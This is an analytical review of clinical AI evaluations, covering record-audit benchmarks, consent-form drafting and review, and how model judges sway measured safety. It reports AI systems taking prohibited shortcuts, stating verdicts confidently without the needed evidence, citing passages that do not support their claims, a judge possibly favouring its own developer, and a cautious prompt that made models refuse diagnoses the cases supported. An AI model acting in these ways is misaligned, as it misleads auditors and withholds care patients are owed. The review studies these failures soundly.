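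The system receives a short question and has to find the evidence itself. It searches one patient's results, notes, prescriptions and scans with tools that log every request, and it can run its own calculations. It also has a library of guidelines and other policies, and must work out which ones apply. Its final report gives a verdict and a confidence level, and cites the records and policies behind them. The logs let evaluators check what the system did without trusting its own account.

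Besides "Yes" and "No", a system can answer "Indeterminate: Lack of Data" when the record lacks evidence that the question requires, or "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous" when the evidence is there but supports more than one reasonable reading. The distinction is useful because an auditor can look for a missing test result, whereas an ambiguous case needs a specialist. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same cases, reports 352 "Yes" labels, 248 "No", 123 "Lack of Data" and 27 "Medically Ambiguous". A program that always answered "Yes" would score 46.9%.

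### Kidney injury after a CT scan

One scenario concerns whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The auditor has to:

1. Find out when the scan took place, which may be later than when a doctor ordered it.
2. Set a baseline. This is the lowest creatinine value from 3 to 12 months before admission or, failing that, the value at admission. If there is neither, the auditor can estimate one for a patient with documented chronic kidney disease.
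3. Collect every creatinine value from the 48 hours after the scan, and look for one that is at least 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline or at least 1.5 times the baseline.
4. Check for long-term dialysis or end-stage kidney disease, because these thresholds then do not apply.

Take an invented patient with a baseline of 0.9 mg/dL, for whom any value of 1.2 or more counts as a rise:

| Record for the 48 hours after the scan | Verdict |
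|---|---|
| Creatinine of 1.0, then 1.3 | Yes |
| Creatinine of 1.0, then 1.1 | No |
| A single value, 1.0 | Lack of Data, because a later peak may have gone unmeasured |
| Creatinine of 1.0, then 1.3, in a patient on long-term dialysis | Medically Ambiguous |

The 16 systems were right on 76.7% of these cases on average, with a range of 60% to 93%. Some of their errors may be disagreements about the rules, because the systems did not see every rule. The question explains how to choose the baseline but does not mention that a "No" requires two values, so a system that answers "No" on one normal value breaks a rule it was not given.

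The rule itself is also open to dispute. If the invented patient had a creatinine of 1.6 before the scan and 1.5 afterwards, the criteria as written would give "Yes", because 1.5 is well above the baseline from months earlier. But a clinician could reasonably object that the injury came before the scan.

### Scoring the investigation

Clinicians wrote four to nine required steps and three to eight prohibited shortcuts for each scenario, worth one or two points each. One prohibited shortcut is to infer a diagnosis from a billing code alone. A model judge, GPT-5.5, compared each report and log with this list. Chatrath and colleagues use these measures:

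- Over-commitment: the share of the 150 indeterminate cases in which the system answers "Yes" or "No".
- Over-abstention: the share of the 600 settled cases in which it gives either indeterminate verdict.
- Process score: points for required steps taken, minus points for shortcuts, divided by all the points available for required steps. The minimum is zero.
- Defect-free accuracy: the share of runs in which the verdict is right and the system took no prohibited shortcut.
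- Success on every run: the share of cases that a system gets right each time it repeats them.

A system that earns 8 of 10 points for required steps and takes one two-point shortcut has a process score of 60%. Because of the shortcut, it gets no credit for defect-free accuracy, even if its verdict is right. Skipping required steps lowers the process score but does not affect defect-free accuracy.

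### Results for 16 systems

Seven of the systems show the range. The AUROC, the measure of discrimination, comes from the follow-up and covers half of the cases.

| System | Accuracy | Defect-free accuracy | Process score | Over-commitment | Over-abstention | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.1% | 71.3% | 78.6% | 38.7% | 7.7% | 0.090 | 0.652 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% | 70.0% | 82.0% | 32.0% | 10.5% | 0.064 | 0.680 |
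| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.9% | 65.6% | 70.8% | 30.7% | 10.8% | 0.046 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 57.9% | 56.4% | 21.3% | 11.2% | 0.256 | 0.563 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.8% | 60.8% | 75.2% | 39.3% | 16.5% | 0.229 | 0.645 |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.9% | 54.7% | 72.5% | 55.3% | 10.5% | 0.191 | 0.676 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 65.3% | 53.1% | 65.9% | 46.0% | 14.0% | 0.187 | 0.711 |

Accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1%. Defect-free accuracy was lower for every system, by 4.8 points for GPT-5.5 and by as much as 14.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ranking by defect-free accuracy moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from seventh place to twelfth and GPT-5.6 Luna from twelfth to seventh. The top two systems kept their places, and the rank correlation between the two orderings is about 0.86, so Chatrath and colleagues exaggerate when they write in a short online summary that this scoring "reorders the leaderboard entirely".

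Runs that contain a shortcut are also more likely to end in a wrong verdict. According to the follow-up, 21.9% of all 12,000 runs contained at least one. Accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average when right verdicts reached with a shortcut were not counted, so shortcuts must have occurred in about 14% of right verdicts and 42% of wrong ones. More than half of the runs with a shortcut ended in a wrong verdict, compared with 29% of all runs. An office that checked the logs for shortcuts would therefore find many of the wrong verdicts, as well as right ones it could not defend.

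### Abstaining on the wrong cases

The over-commitment rate (21.3% to 55.3%) was higher than the over-abstention rate (7.3% to 16.5%) in all 16 systems, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system "under-abstains". This holds for the rates but not for every system's counts, because there are four times as many settled cases as indeterminate ones. Opus 5 over-committed in 48 cases and over-abstained in 63, so it gave 165 indeterminate verdicts, compared with 150 in the reference labels.

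The same calculation shows that seven of the 16 systems abstained more often than the labels required. Their problem was abstaining on the wrong cases. Others, such as MiniMax M3 with about 130 indeterminate verdicts, abstained too rarely.

Chatrath and colleagues also argue that the pattern comes from the systems rather than the mix of labels, because it reappears in a subset of 148 cases with a higher share of indeterminate ones. But each rate uses only one kind of case, so a different mix would probably not change it much.

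Over-commitment is probably the most dangerous error, because nothing in the report shows the auditor that anything is missing. It accounted for 48 of Opus 5's 183 wrong verdicts. Another 68 confused "Yes" with "No", 63 were over-abstentions, and four confused the two indeterminate verdicts.

These systems recognised gaps much less often than the models tested on FDA drug labels, which refused nearly all of the unanswerable questions. Many of those questions named something that appeared nowhere in the label. In a patient's record, the system may have to detect that an expected test never took place, even though plenty of related evidence points to an answer. When Chatrath and colleagues revised the prompt's guidance on ambiguity, the systems recognised roughly three times as many ambiguous cases, but overall accuracy stayed about the same.

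### Confidence and accuracy

ECE ranged from 0.046 to 0.262. The three best-calibrated systems, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, were also the three most accurate. Excluding the three Gemini systems, more accurate systems were generally better calibrated, with a correlation of about −0.74 between accuracy and ECE. Chatrath and colleagues stress that ECE does not rank the systems as accuracy does, because the Gemini systems had middling accuracy and the worst calibration. The Gemini systems used only four or five different confidence values on half of the cases, and often stated 100%.

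In the follow-up, the more accurate systems tended to be better calibrated, but their confidence did not tend to be better at separating their right verdicts from their wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this discrimination, ranged from 0.563 to 0.711 and was essentially unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of −0.12). Qwen 3.7 Plus, the least accurate system, had the highest AUROC.

The systems' stated confidence also didn't reflect a large difference in accuracy between "Yes" and "No" verdicts. In results pooled across all the systems for half of the cases, "Yes" was right 86% of the time and "No" 66% of the time, but average confidence was 89% for both. An auditor with limited time should probably recheck the "No" verdicts first, whatever confidence the system states.

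### The cirrhosis case

Chatrath and colleagues describe a patient with cirrhosis who came into hospital with hepatic encephalopathy, a confused state that develops when a damaged liver no longer removes toxins from the blood. An episode usually has a trigger, which the auditor has to identify. In a blog post also titled *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) explain that the systems found real candidates. The patient had stopped taking the medicine that clears the toxins, and had abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys.

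The patient also had fluid in the abdomen. Infection of that fluid is the most dangerous possible trigger, and doctors can confirm or rule it out only by drawing a sample with a needle. Nobody did so during the admission, so the reference verdict is "Lack of Data".

| Systems | Verdict | Stated confidence | Required steps taken, of five | Prohibited shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, including Sonnet 5 and all three Gemini systems | Yes | 85–100% | 1 to 3 | Yes |
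| Five, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 | Yes | 78–92% | 2 or 3 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 88% | 3 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.7 Plus | Lack of Data | 0%, 95% and 50% | 0 | No |

Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict. Seven of them ruled out the infection without a fluid sample, relying on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray. Only GPT-5.6 Sol cited the missing test as a reason to escalate the case, and it still answered "No".

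Five of the nine process criteria are required steps and four are prohibited shortcuts. The three systems with the right verdict avoided the shortcuts, to their credit, but took none of the required steps. A system that did very little and fell back on "Lack of Data" would have scored the same. DeepSeek reported 0% confidence in its correct verdict, which is hard to interpret. The figure may refer to its confidence in any definite answer.

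This case shows a weakness in defect-free accuracy. All three undocumented verdicts count as defect-free successes because the verdict was right and the system took no shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol gets no credit for its much better investigation. A stricter measure would also require the system to take the steps that the verdict depends on, in this case checking whether someone had tested the fluid.

The label is also debatable. A clinician could reasonably answer "Yes" on the grounds that stopping the medicine was a sufficient trigger, while noting that nobody had ruled out an infection. On that view, the serious error was claiming that an infection had been ruled out, and five of the twelve systems that answered "Yes" did not claim this.

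### Citing records and rules

Nearly all the record numbers that the systems cited were real, and the cited evidence supported 87% to 97% of their clinical claims. But their reports covered only 60% to 84% of the findings that the scenarios required.

Their use of policies followed the same pattern. At least 95% of each system's policy citations led to a real passage, and 76% to 90% of the documents it cited governed the case. But the systems cited only 41% to 70% of the governing documents. An auditor who saw real, relevant rules in such a report might not realise that another rule also applied. The cited passages also often failed to support the claims attached to them, with average support between 47% and 81%.

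A right verdict is also weak evidence that the system consulted the rules. When Chatrath and colleagues took the policy library away from five systems, the changes in accuracy ranged from −4.7 to +2.7 points, and none was statistically reliable on 148 cases. The systems may have learned the guidelines in training, or the question may have contained enough information.

Relying on memory is risky in compliance work because the version of a rule matters. Chatrath and colleagues date the MIMIC-IV records to 2008–2019, but some of the standards they name are newer, including a 2022 heart-failure guideline and a 2023 transfusion guideline. In a real audit, auditors would normally apply the rules in force when the doctors made their decisions. One of the criteria that model judges disagreed on most concerned a heart-failure treatment whose status depends on the period. Trial monitors face the same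 issue whenever investigators amend a protocol.

### Asking the same question three times

Five systems went through 148 of the cases three times:

| System | Average accuracy | Right on all three runs | Same wrong verdict on all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.7% | 64.2% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 60.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.8% | 63.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.3% | 59.5% | 18.9% |
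| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.6% | 48.0% | 20.9% |

The rate of success on every run was 8 to 13 points below average accuracy. Even when its three verdicts agreed, GPT-5.6 Luna was wrong 30% of the time. In their blog post, Chatrath and colleagues call the systems "stably wrong, not randomly wrong" and conclude that "re-running won't catch the error".

Their own figures are more encouraging. GPT-5.5 was wrong in 28.2% of its runs. Cases in which it gave the same wrong verdict every time account for 13.5 percentage points of that. The other 14.7 points, or 52% of its errors, came from the 23% of cases in which its runs disagreed. Repeating the audit to find such disagreements would therefore flag 36% to 52% of errors, depending on which of the five systems was used, at three times the cost.

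Using a model's stated confidence is cheaper and may identify errors nearly as well. The follow-up's figures imply that the 21% of verdicts in which GPT-5.5 was least confident contained about 42% of its errors, though on a different set of cases. When Chatrath and colleagues raised Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to high, it wrote 72% more text, but its accuracy rose by less than one point.

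### Who decided the right answers

Models also produced most of the reference labels. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) call the reliability of this increasingly common practice "underexamined" in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had the full rules and judged every case, and the majority verdict became the label. All three agreed on 556 cases and two agreed on 183. Clinicians decided the remaining 11. The 16 systems tested also included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 5, a later version of Opus 4.8.

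To check the labels, Chatrath and colleagues had clinicians judge 75 cases, 70 of which had a majority label. The clinicians agreed with 64 of those 70 labels (91%, kappa 0.87), including all 46 unanimous labels but only 18 of the 24 on which the models had split. The sample overrepresented split cases, so agreement across all the benchmark's majority labels would be about 94%, leaving roughly 46 labels that a clinician would reject. Because the sample included only 24 split cases, that number could be as low as 18 or as high as 85. For comparison, the best and worst systems differ in accuracy by 81 cases.

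The 91% figure makes the check look stronger than it was, because the clinicians judged from the evidence in the three models' reports and did not search the records themselves. They did not know which model wrote which report. If all three models had overlooked the same note, the clinician would not have known it existed. The perfect agreement on unanimous cases is therefore unsurprising. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that the review is "not truly independent", but their blog post refers to "independent clinician judgment".

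Clinicians also disagreed with each other. Two of them separately reviewed the same 25 cases and gave the same verdict on 80% (kappa 0.69), even though they had the written rules and the evidence laid out for them. At most one of them could be right on each case where they differed, so their average accuracy was at most 90% (80% + 20% ÷ 2). Twenty-five cases give only a rough estimate, but some of the systems' "errors" are probably cases on which experts would also differ.

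Chatrath and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the labels agreed with each clinician (kappas of 0.87 and 0.81) more closely than the two clinicians agreed with each other. But both clinicians had read the kind of reports that produced the labels, which could have drawn them both towards the majority verdict.

The hardest scenario, on the severity of pneumonia, may rest on a doubtful standard. The systems averaged 37.1% on it. GPT-5.4 mini, one of the weakest systems overall, did best with 63%, while GPT-5.6 Sol got 23% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 10%. The labels may follow a convention that most systems did not know and a few happened to match, though 30 cases are too few to be sure.

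Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by using errors that do not depend on clinical judgment. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) includes a task in which a system searches patient records for faulty data, such as prescriptions with a misplaced decimal point. On one such task, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any in CliniCARE-Bench, found all 69 groups of errors, and about 79% of the rows it flagged contained errors. Sonnet 5.5 had similar precision (80%) but found only 58 groups, and ten of the 11 it missed were misplaced decimal points in prescriptions. This task is closer to the data checks that trial monitors perform, and evaluators can see which errors the weaker system missed, but it does not test whether a system can recognise an ambiguous case.

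### GPT-5.5 as label-maker, judge and top scorer

GPT-5.5 helped to set the labels, judged the investigations and came first on accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues address this overlap by pointing out that accuracy involves no judge, because a program compares each verdict with the label. GPT-5.5 cast only one of three votes on the labels, and its vote made no difference in the 556 unanimous cases.

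This is a reasonable defence of the accuracy figures as a whole, but not of GPT-5.5's first place. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 5 by about four cases, and its vote could have decided the label in many of the 183 split cases. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped make the labels and came seventh, so helping to make them did not guarantee a high score.

Five model judges graded the investigations three times each to produce the process scores. They disagreed on about 16% of the criteria, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.65, but their overall scores were statistically interchangeable. The choice of judge therefore probably matters little for a system's average process score.

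Defect-free accuracy is more sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because a single wrongly flagged shortcut makes a run lose credit. If a scenario has five prohibited shortcuts and the judge wrongly flags each one 2% of the time, about 10% of clean runs will fail. The real rate must be lower, at least for GPT-5.5, because only 6% of its right verdicts had any flag. If the judge made such mistakes equally often for every system, they could explain at most 6 of the 20 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

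The judge might still have graded long investigations more harshly, because it read logs that were too long to grade at once in parts and counted a shortcut if it appeared to occur in any part. The Gemini systems took the most turns and had three of the largest drops in accuracy. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor result is probably real, because it also consulted the smallest share of the required record sources, which a program calculates without the judge.

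GPT-5.5 alone judged whether the cited evidence supported each claim and whether the report covered the required findings. A second round of grading gave nearly the same scores, which shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was unbiased. OpenAI's five systems took the top five places for supported claims. Chatrath and colleagues argue that GPT-5.5 did not favour itself, because it ranked fourth among the five, and they attribute the lead to OpenAI's agent software. But all five share that software and a developer, so the comparison cannot rule out a preference for the way OpenAI's models write. Chatrath and colleagues agree that the direct test is to repeat the grading with an independent judge, which they leave to future work.

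### How much a person would have to review

In the follow-up, Chatrath and colleagues estimated what share of verdicts a person would have to review for the system and the reviewer together to reach 76% accuracy. They chose a confidence cut-off, with a safety margin, on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half (72.8% and 72.5%). On the second half, a person would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

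These estimates assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, the highest average accuracy possible given that the two clinicians agreed 80% of the time. If reviewers are right only 80% of the time, they need to check 41.6% of Sonnet 5's verdicts and 68.8% of GPT-5.4's. A system whose confidence is less informative therefore depends much more on accurate reviewers.

The workload also grows if a right verdict reached by a prohibited shortcut counts as a failure. The share of verdicts that a person must review, averaged over all the systems and a range of accuracy targets, rises from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, a person would have to review every verdict from all three Gemini systems. Chatrath and colleagues write that GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 become "two undeployable systems" under this rule, but their table shows that both still meet the target if a person reviews 46.9% and 41.6% of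 their verdicts, respectively. The calculation still assumes that reviewers succeed 90% of the time, but success now also requires them to avoid prohibited shortcuts, and nobody has measured how often they do.

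## Consent documents and cautious prompts graded by other models

A program can check an audit verdict against its label, but deciding whether a newly drafted consent form meets the rules takes judgment. When there are hundreds of forms to grade, researchers often give the job to a model. In one such experiment, GPT-4o graded consent forms it had drafted itself. In another, a prompt that told clinical models to be more cautious looked almost twice as effective when one model judged the responses as when another did.

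### Consent forms graded on 18 rules

*InformGen* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that drafts sections of a consent form from a trial's protocol. The system first extracts two tables from the protocol, one showing the schedule of visits and tests and the other listing each procedure's risks. GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini then writes each section from retrieved passages and, where relevant, these tables. The test covered 900 trials, mostly in cancer.

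To score compliance, Wang and colleagues turned the FDA's guidance on informed consent into a table of rules. They used the 18 rules that apply to four sections: the purpose of the research (two rules), its procedures (five), its duration (two) and its risks (nine). GPT-4o checked whether each draft followed each rule, and the compliance score is the share of rules followed. InformGen scored close to 100% in most cases. A baseline that used the same models with ordinary retrieval and only general drafting advice scored 82% to 90% on procedures and 73% to 75% on risks. Its drafts often did not identify which procedures were experimental.

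The 18 rules cover only part of a consent form. The same table has rules on the freedom to refuse or withdraw, alternatives to joining the trial, and confidentiality, but Wang and colleagues didn't score the sections that contain them. Some of the 18 are also hard to grade as followed or violated. Six begin with a condition such as "when appropriate". Another states that it "is not necessary to describe all possible risks", which seems hard for a draft to violate.

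InformGen also seems to have been given the rules it was graded on. Wang and colleagues write that they attached rules from the guidance to each section, and they credit "explicit regulatory guidance" for the high scores, though a figure caption suggests that the FDA rules were used only for grading. If the system did have the rules, its lead over the baseline may come mainly from that. A hospital would supply them anyway, so this is no objection to using the system, but testing whether the extracted tables and better retrieval improved compliance would require a baseline with the same rules. GPT-4o might also misread a rule in the same way as drafter and as judge, much as GPT-5.5 could have favoured itself in the patient-record audits.

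### What a rule-by-rule score misses

The judge compared each draft with a rule and didn't need the protocol, so the compliance score doesn't measure whether the risks in a draft are real or invented. Wang and colleagues measured factual accuracy separately, using GPT-4o to take up to five key facts per section from the human-written form for the same trial and check whether the draft stated them correctly. InformGen scored just over 85% on risks and procedures, so roughly one in seven key facts was missing or wrong even though the drafts had almost perfect compliance scores.

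The section on duration best shows the difference between following the rules and getting the facts right. Its two rules require the form to state how long participation lasts and how many visits it involves. InformGen nearly always followed them, but its facts most needed correcting in this section. A form that gives six visits when the protocol requires twelve still follows the rule on visits. In a further test on 20 trials, people corrected the extracted tables before the model wrote the text, and accuracy reached 80% to 95%.

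Even the accuracy score checks only the facts on its list, so a draft loses no points for adding a false one. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that can matter. This blinded study compared consent texts by DeepSeek-V4-pro and by physicians for 70 rheumatology patients. The texts were for approved treatments, not research. Three rheumatologists gave the model's texts a median of 60 points and the physicians' texts 50, and rated the model's coverage of risks, benefits and alternatives higher. Other physicians then checked every clinical statement against the patient's record and found unsupported content in 27.1% of the model's texts and in none of the physicians'.

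A consent form that follows the rules may still be hard for participants to understand, and testing this requires having people read it. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, randomised 334 people to a long, medium or short research consent form and measured their comprehension. Readability formulas are a poor substitute for such tests. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, describes a Korean study in which a model shortened the sentences of consent documents for liver surgery. Two readability measures improved, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower.

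### Checking GPT-4o against people

Human annotators graded the drafts for 100 of the trials. For procedures and risks, GPT-4o agreed with them on more than 80% of the rules they judged to be followed and more than 85% of those they judged to be violated. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable judge.

However, the check used a different grading task from the one behind the headline score. Annotators and GPT-4o could both answer "Partial Yes", whereas in the main test GPT-4o could only answer that a draft followed or violated a rule. The change may have mattered a good deal, since the baseline's compliance on procedures and risks in this sample was nearly half of InformGen's, a much larger gap than in the main test. The agreement figures are also hard to combine with the headline score, because if a judge recognises only about 80% of the rules that a draft follows, even perfect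 drafts will score about 80%.

For the purpose and duration sections, Wang and colleagues report that the judge's true negative rate was noticeably lower than its true positive rate, and infer that the judge was stricter than the annotators. If "positive" means that the draft follows the rule, the inference is backwards, because the judge was passing drafts that the annotators thought broke the rule. These sections probably contained few violations, so the rate is uncertain either way. The paper also does not report how often the annotators agreed with each other on compliance. These criticisms apply to the preprint; a journal version appeared in 2026 as *Compliance and factuality of large language models for clinical research document generation*.

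### Consent forms reviewed for data reuse

Reference labels from people can reveal errors that a high score hides. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 at the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim to determine from existing consent forms how the company may reuse the trial data. The model answered 21 questions about each form, such as whether outside researchers may have the data. For 16 of them, it could answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", where "N/A" covers both forms that don't mention the matter and forms that are unclear about it.

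On the first 438 forms, the model was right 81.6% of the time. Experts then revised the prompts three times while working through 488 new forms, and accuracy rose from 84.0% on the first 89 forms to 92.1% on the last 104. Adding up the results by reference label for the 16 questions over all 488 forms gives:

| Experts' answer | Number of answers | Model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4,849 | 94% |
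| No | 205 | 82% |
| N/A | 2,754 | 81% |

In 524 cases, almost half of its errors, the model gave a definite answer where the experts found no clear statement in the form. It cited real passages but read permission or prohibition into them, so a reviewer who checks only that the quotation exists would miss the mistake.

The worst result was for other restrictions on reuse, the wording a company most needs to notice. The model found it in 10 of the 108 forms that contained it and reported it in 43 forms that didn't. Its accuracy on this question was 71.1%, lower than the 77.9% that a program would get by always answering "no". In the final round, the average for all questions reached its highest level, but accuracy on whether the company may use the data to study any medication fell to 59.6%.

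All 21 answers were right for 186 of the 488 forms (38%). That is nearly four times as many as expected if the errors had been spread evenly and independently, so the errors were concentrated in certain forms. Every answer was right for all ten Norwegian forms, but for only six of the 51 from South Korea and one of the 15 from Japan. An office could use this pattern to decide which forms need a full human review.

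These labels were not fully independent of the model either. In the 488-form validation, the experts set the correct answers while comparing them with the model's output, which could have biased their answers towards it. Amugongo and colleagues also used an example from the validation forms in the final version of the prompts. They acknowledge that they had no blinded outside experts and didn't test whether users notice the model's errors.

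### A cautious prompt under two judges

Afrasyab (2026) examined both the models and their judges in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*. The study tested whether a prompt can stop models from giving confident clinical answers when they lack the information. The prompt tells the model to list what evidence it has and what is missing, judge whether the evidence is sufficient, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it isn't. Jeon and Lee found that changing the prompt changed the models' stated confidence, whereas this study measured what the models did.

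Four models answered 300 items each, once with the cautious prompt and once with a standard one, giving 1,200 pairs of answers. The items came from Real-POCQi (questions physicians ask while treating patients), HealthBench (health conversations) and MedRBench (diagnostic cases), and Afrasyab had removed information from many of them. The primary endpoint was the rate of unsafe overconfident answers, meaning definite diagnoses or plans based on insufficient or contradictory information. When the primary judge, GPT-5.4-nano, graded the answers, this rate fell by 24.7 points (95% confidence interval 21.8 to 27.7), from 49.3% with the standard prompt to 24.7% with the cautious one. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers with the same instructions, the rate fell by 13.1 points.

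The two judges graded 3,534 answers in all, including some from an additional test with contradictory evidence. They agreed on 67%, with a kappa of 0.19. Afrasyab reports the two kinds of disagreement, and the kappa implies approximate values for the other two cells:

| | Sonnet 5: unsafe | Sonnet 5: safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano: unsafe | about 230 | 1,147 |
| GPT-5.4-nano: safe | 15 | about 2,140 |

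GPT-5.4-nano rated about 39% of the answers unsafe and Sonnet 5 about 7%. The paper's inconsistent definition of "unsafe" may partly explain the gap. In one passage, an unsafe answer neither states its uncertainty nor requests the missing information, while in another, either failure is enough. The stricter reading would favour the cautious prompt, which includes an instruction to list the missing evidence. By the primary judge's count, requests for missing information rose from 10.6% to 63.8% of answers.

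### What the clinicians found

Three physicians reviewed samples of the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them or how the judges had graded them. In a set of 120, the majority of the physicians considered 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano had graded 44% unsafe. In another set, Afrasyab oversampled answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe. The physicians agreed with Sonnet 5 on all 46 of these that they could assess.

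The human review also had weaknesses. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings from the second set because the physician rated 87.8% of the answers unsafe and gave nearly identical explanations on 79 of 90 items. The two remaining raters had to skip 21 of the 90 answers, most often because the text was cut off. A third set of 72 answers included more that were likely to be unsafe, so that Afrasyab could estimate how many unsafe answers GPT-5.4-nano missed. The judge flagged all six answers that the majority of raters considered unsafe, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 0.61 to 1. The judge also wrongly flagged 45% of the safe answers.

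The judge flagged only 24.7% of the answers written with the cautious prompt. A constant false-alarm rate of 45% therefore can't explain the main result, because the judge would have flagged at least 45% of the answers under either prompt. The third set also included answers from a prompt that forced models to commit, and those answers may have drawn more false alarms. Still, the judge's error rate appears to depend on how an answer is written, so a prompt that changes the writing could lower the measured danger without making the answers safer. If Sonnet 5 was right about every answer, 11.6 of the 24.7 points came from a fall in false alarms.

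Afrasyab recommends reporting such effects as directional and relative instead of as absolute rates. But the relative effect also depends on the judge. The rate fell by half under GPT-5.4-nano's grading. The totals in the table imply that it fell by at least three-quarters under Sonnet 5's, from between 13% and 17% to 4% or less. Sonnet 5's grades therefore show a larger relative gain than GPT-5.4-nano's, although the gain in percentage points is smaller.

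The direction of the effect is more certain. With the same four section headings, GPT-5.4-nano rated 22.9% of answers unsafe when the prompt asked for caution and 79.8% when it told the model to commit, so the headings alone don't explain the difference. The direction was uncertain for Gemini 3.5 Flash, though. In the test with contradictory evidence, the cautious prompt seemed to make its answers worse according to GPT-5.4-nano but not according to Sonnet 5.

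### The cost in correct diagnoses

The endpoint counts a refusal to diagnose as safe even when the case contains enough information. Afrasyab therefore measured correct diagnoses on 330 pairs of answers to complete cases. They fell from 80.3% to 50.3% with the cautious prompt, while abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. The cost varied greatly between models:

| Model | Unsafe, standard prompt | Unsafe, cautious prompt | Change in correct diagnoses |
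|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |

The four changes average 19 points, so the overall loss could be 30 only if Gemini supplied over 40% of the 330 pairs. Afrasyab also calls Gemini's safety gain small, although it was the second largest under the primary judge. Either way, the conclusion holds that the prompt was a poor trade-off for Gemini and a reasonable one for GPT-5.5. However, another model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the diagnoses, and no clinician checked its grades.

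### Several judges, and their limits

The obvious remedy is to use more than one judge. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, several models voted on whether summaries of hospital stays contained facts that clinicians considered essential. Their majority agreed with that of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, the kappa was only about 0.4 among five models and among three people, but 0.67 between the two panels. Voting evidently cancels some individual errors, at least on the fairly narrow question of whether a text supports a fact.

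A panel works less well when its judges apply different thresholds. Requiring both of Afrasyab's judges to label an answer unsafe would give almost exactly Sonnet 5's results, while requiring only one would give almost exactly GPT-5.4-nano's. Choosing a voting rule therefore amounts to choosing a judge, so something outside the panel has to determine which rule to use. Adding models also helps less when they share errors, as the nine in Kohli's panel did.

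Blinded clinicians can settle whether the judges are right, but unsafe answers are rare, so random samples need to be large. If clinicians consider 6.7% of answers unsafe, they have to read about 750 to find 50. Sampling only the answers on which judges disagree requires much less reading, and it was enough to show that GPT-5.4-nano called too many answers unsafe. But it leaves out unsafe answers that both judges missed, so the sample should also include some answers that both called safe.

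### Rules in place of judgment, and better agreement statistics

*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) combines several of these remedies. Four open models searched the medical literature to answer 65 questions from recent Cochrane reviews, and a model judge graded each answer one criterion at a time. In a pilot, the judge made mistakes about whether models had cited sources they never retrieved, so Gumus used a program for that check, which compares the identifiers in the answer with those in the search log. The program is reliable but matches identifiers literally, and eight of the ten answers it penalised had only a mistyped identifier for a source the model had retrieved.

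A similar program could check a consent form's visit count and duration against the protocol, but not whether the form describes a risk fairly. Automatic measures of wording can also mislead. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, changing the prompt improved such measures while the number of patient documents with a critical error rose from 5 to 10 out of 25, though with such a small sample the increase could be due to chance.

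Gumus also has the judge grade an empty answer, which should meet no criterion. This check takes almost no effort, and the first attempt exposed a fault, because for 14 of 30 questions the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal to answer. The same check on InformGen's rules would show whether the judge marks a blank page as complying with the rule about not listing every risk.

Because most answers meet most criteria, Gumus reports Gwet's AC1 and macro-F1 as well as kappa. These statistics are useful, but they don't show which way the judges disagree. For Afrasyab's two judges, the reconstructed table gives an AC1 of about 0.49, much higher than the kappa of 0.19. Publishing the table would show readers that 99% of the disagreements went in one direction, which they can't tell from either statistic.

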